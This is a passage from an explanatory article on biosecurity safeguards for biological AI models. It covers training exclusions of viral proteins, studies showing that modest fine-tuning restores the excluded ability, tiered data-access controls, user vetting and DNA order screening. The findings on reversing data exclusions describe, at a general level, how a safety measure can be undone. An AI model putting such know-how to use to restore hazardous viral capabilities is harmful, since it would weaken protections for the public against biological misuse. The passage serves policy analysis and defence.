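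Excluding viral proteins from training made the models worse at predicting them and left predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size. From the smallest size to the largest, models trained without viral proteins improved only about a third as much as unfiltered models at predicting viral mutations, though the margin of error was wide. On other proteins, they improved 99% as much.

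A fairly narrow exclusion caused much of the loss in predictive performance. In the second-largest model, removing all viral proteins and their close relatives took out 42 times as much data as removing only those from human-infecting viruses, but the loss was only 1.6 times as large. Broader exclusions made more difference in larger models.

Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins then restored the models to the level of their unfiltered counterparts, or very close to it. This took only modest computing resources at every size. Larger models needed more, both in absolute terms and as a share of their original training, so reversing the exclusions might become seriously difficult for much bigger models. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and used a single design, which was relatively weak on viruses to begin with, so the pattern across sizes is less certain than the finding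 that all of these exclusions could be undone.

AISI summarises exclusion in these models as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable".

### Why text models seemed to hold out longer

In *Deep Ignorance*, text models trained without dual-use biology still scored below their unfiltered counterpart after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. The protein models caught up with their unfiltered counterparts. The studies measured different things, so this contrast doesn't show that exclusion works for text and fails for biological sequences.

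O'Brien and colleagues used an exam on specialist facts, while the biological studies mostly measured how well a model predicts sequences. Sequence prediction is closer to the measure Glarou and Jaggi used, and exclusion looked fragile on that measure in text models too.

This can't be the whole explanation. Maiwald and colleagues also tested how well the models predict the effects of mutations, a more practical skill than predicting sequences, and that ability recovered too. In the larger models, it took less fine-tuning to recover than performance on the slowest sequence test did.

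How long an exclusion lasts probably also depends on the kind of data left out. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that suitable documents would be hard to collect, but biological sequences are already in a form a model can learn from, and most of the relevant ones are public. Maiwald and colleagues therefore left the effort of finding data out of their estimates, though they say that finding it may take more effort for other kinds of model.

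A protein model trained without viruses may also have less missing knowledge to restore, because it has still learned how proteins in general are built and may need only the peculiarities of the missing groups. For a model that predicts sequences, viruses may be a fairly small extension of what it has already learned, even though they sound like the kind of whole scientific field for which Casper and colleagues expected exclusion to work best. No study has tested this explanation directly.

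O'Brien and colleagues warn that attacks are hard to compare even among text models, because teams use different models, data and settings. It would be fairer to test text and biological models on a practical task and record how much fine-tuning each needs to match the same model trained on unfiltered data. This still would not measure harm, since Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet links scores like theirs to biological risk.

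Rathi and Radford found that larger text models needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of their original training, while larger protein models needed more. If the pattern in proteins continues, exclusion would be harder to undo in the large models that cause the most concern. Neither study included a model close to the size of the largest ESM3.

### Controlling the data

An exclusion is easy to reverse if anyone can download what the developer left out. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose restricting access to the most sensitive data before it becomes public. Black and the five others who wrote the fine-tuning study also worked on this proposal, so the two are not independent. However, more than 100 researchers endorsed the general idea of data controls at a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering.

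The proposal has five levels. The vast majority of biological data would be at level 0, with no restrictions. At level 1 the provider would keep records of who uses the data, and at level 2 it would also verify their identities. Level 3 would require approval of the intended use, and level 4 would add screening in advance. The highest levels are for data that links changes in a pathogen to its danger to people. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, which introduces an interview with proposal co-author Jassi Pannu, gives an estimate that only 1% of data would face additional restrictions.

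Researchers would work with the most sensitive data in secure computing environments. They would submit code to run on the data and receive only results that had passed a check, and they could not take away a model trained on the most hazardous material. Health researchers already study patient records in such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England, but do not use them for large AI training runs, which would need much more computing power.

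Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent board to write the rules and apply them to all scientists, because many existing US rules cover only those with government funding. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal. Other countries would need similar rules, or the data could appear elsewhere.

The proposal covers only newly created data. It can't withdraw sequences that are already public, so it would not repair the exclusion in Evo 2. Its value depends on whether future dangerous abilities will need data that doesn't exist yet. Righetti and colleagues think data may well be the main bottleneck. They estimate that AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, cost about $1 million to train, while the public collection of protein structures it learned from cost about $12 billion and took decades to build.

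But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict how well a virus will thrive from sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that their higher levels are meant to protect. If these predictions become good enough, the levels would need revising. Results from protein models are more encouraging for data controls. When Maiwald and colleagues excluded only some families of viruses from training, the models got worse mainly on those families, which means they could not make up for the missing data by learning from the others.

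### Vetting users and screening DNA orders

Another option is not to publish the most capable models. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a January 2026 framework by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello of NTI, a security organisation. Under this framework, access to a biological AI tool would depend on the tool's risk. Righetti and colleagues similarly recommend that developers of powerful biological models verify their users' identities.

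Vetting would give such models some of the protections of a closed service, but it would also end the free access that has let small laboratories adapt them. It comes too late for Evo 2 and ESM3-open, which are already public. Biological models are also relatively cheap to build. Righetti and colleagues mention that three graduate students took four months to make an open model as accurate as the latest AlphaFold, so if one developer restricts a model, someone else may still release a similar one.

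Developers could at least test their models before publishing them. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a commitment to do so, but according to figures cited by Righetti and colleagues, developers ran biosecurity tests on fewer than 2.5% of biological model releases. Evo 2 and ESM3 were among the exceptions.

The last proposed safeguard is screening DNA orders. A digital design can't infect anyone until somebody makes it, and laboratories often order DNA from specialist companies. Those companies can stop a dangerous order, whichever model produced the design, if they check what was ordered and who ordered it. Righetti and colleagues want governments to make this screening mandatory, and expect it to withstand advances in coding agents better than data exclusion or refusals will. Screening would still have to improve, because AI can produce designs that look unlike any known threat. *Deterrence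 by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biological security, covers controls on data, AI tools and DNA synthesis together as parts of prevention.

### The cost to vaccine research

People who develop vaccines and treatments need models that work well on viruses. Black and colleagues give the example of designing vaccine components, because speed matters in an epidemic. They also mention gene therapy, where a model that can generate working viral genomes could be useful.

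A model that has never trained on viral proteins would presumably be a worse starting point for detecting worrying new variants and improving antibodies. Researchers have used earlier ESM models for both. Biohub says that BioNTech and InstaDeep fine-tuned one on viral proteins during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that it flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them.

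How much an exclusion hinders useful research depends on how durable it is. If a public-health laboratory can restore the missing ability with a little fine-tuning, the exclusion barely hinders its work, but someone with harmful aims can do the same. A more durable exclusion would hinder both. Controlled access could avoid this trade-off by giving only approved researchers the excluded data or an unfiltered model. None of the studies of Evo 2 or the protein models measured how much the exclusions have slowed useful research.

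The trade-off is hardest during an outbreak, when researchers around the world need data on the new pathogen immediately. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That would protect vaccine work when it is most urgent, but the data would be permanently public, and anyone could use it to fine-tune an open model.
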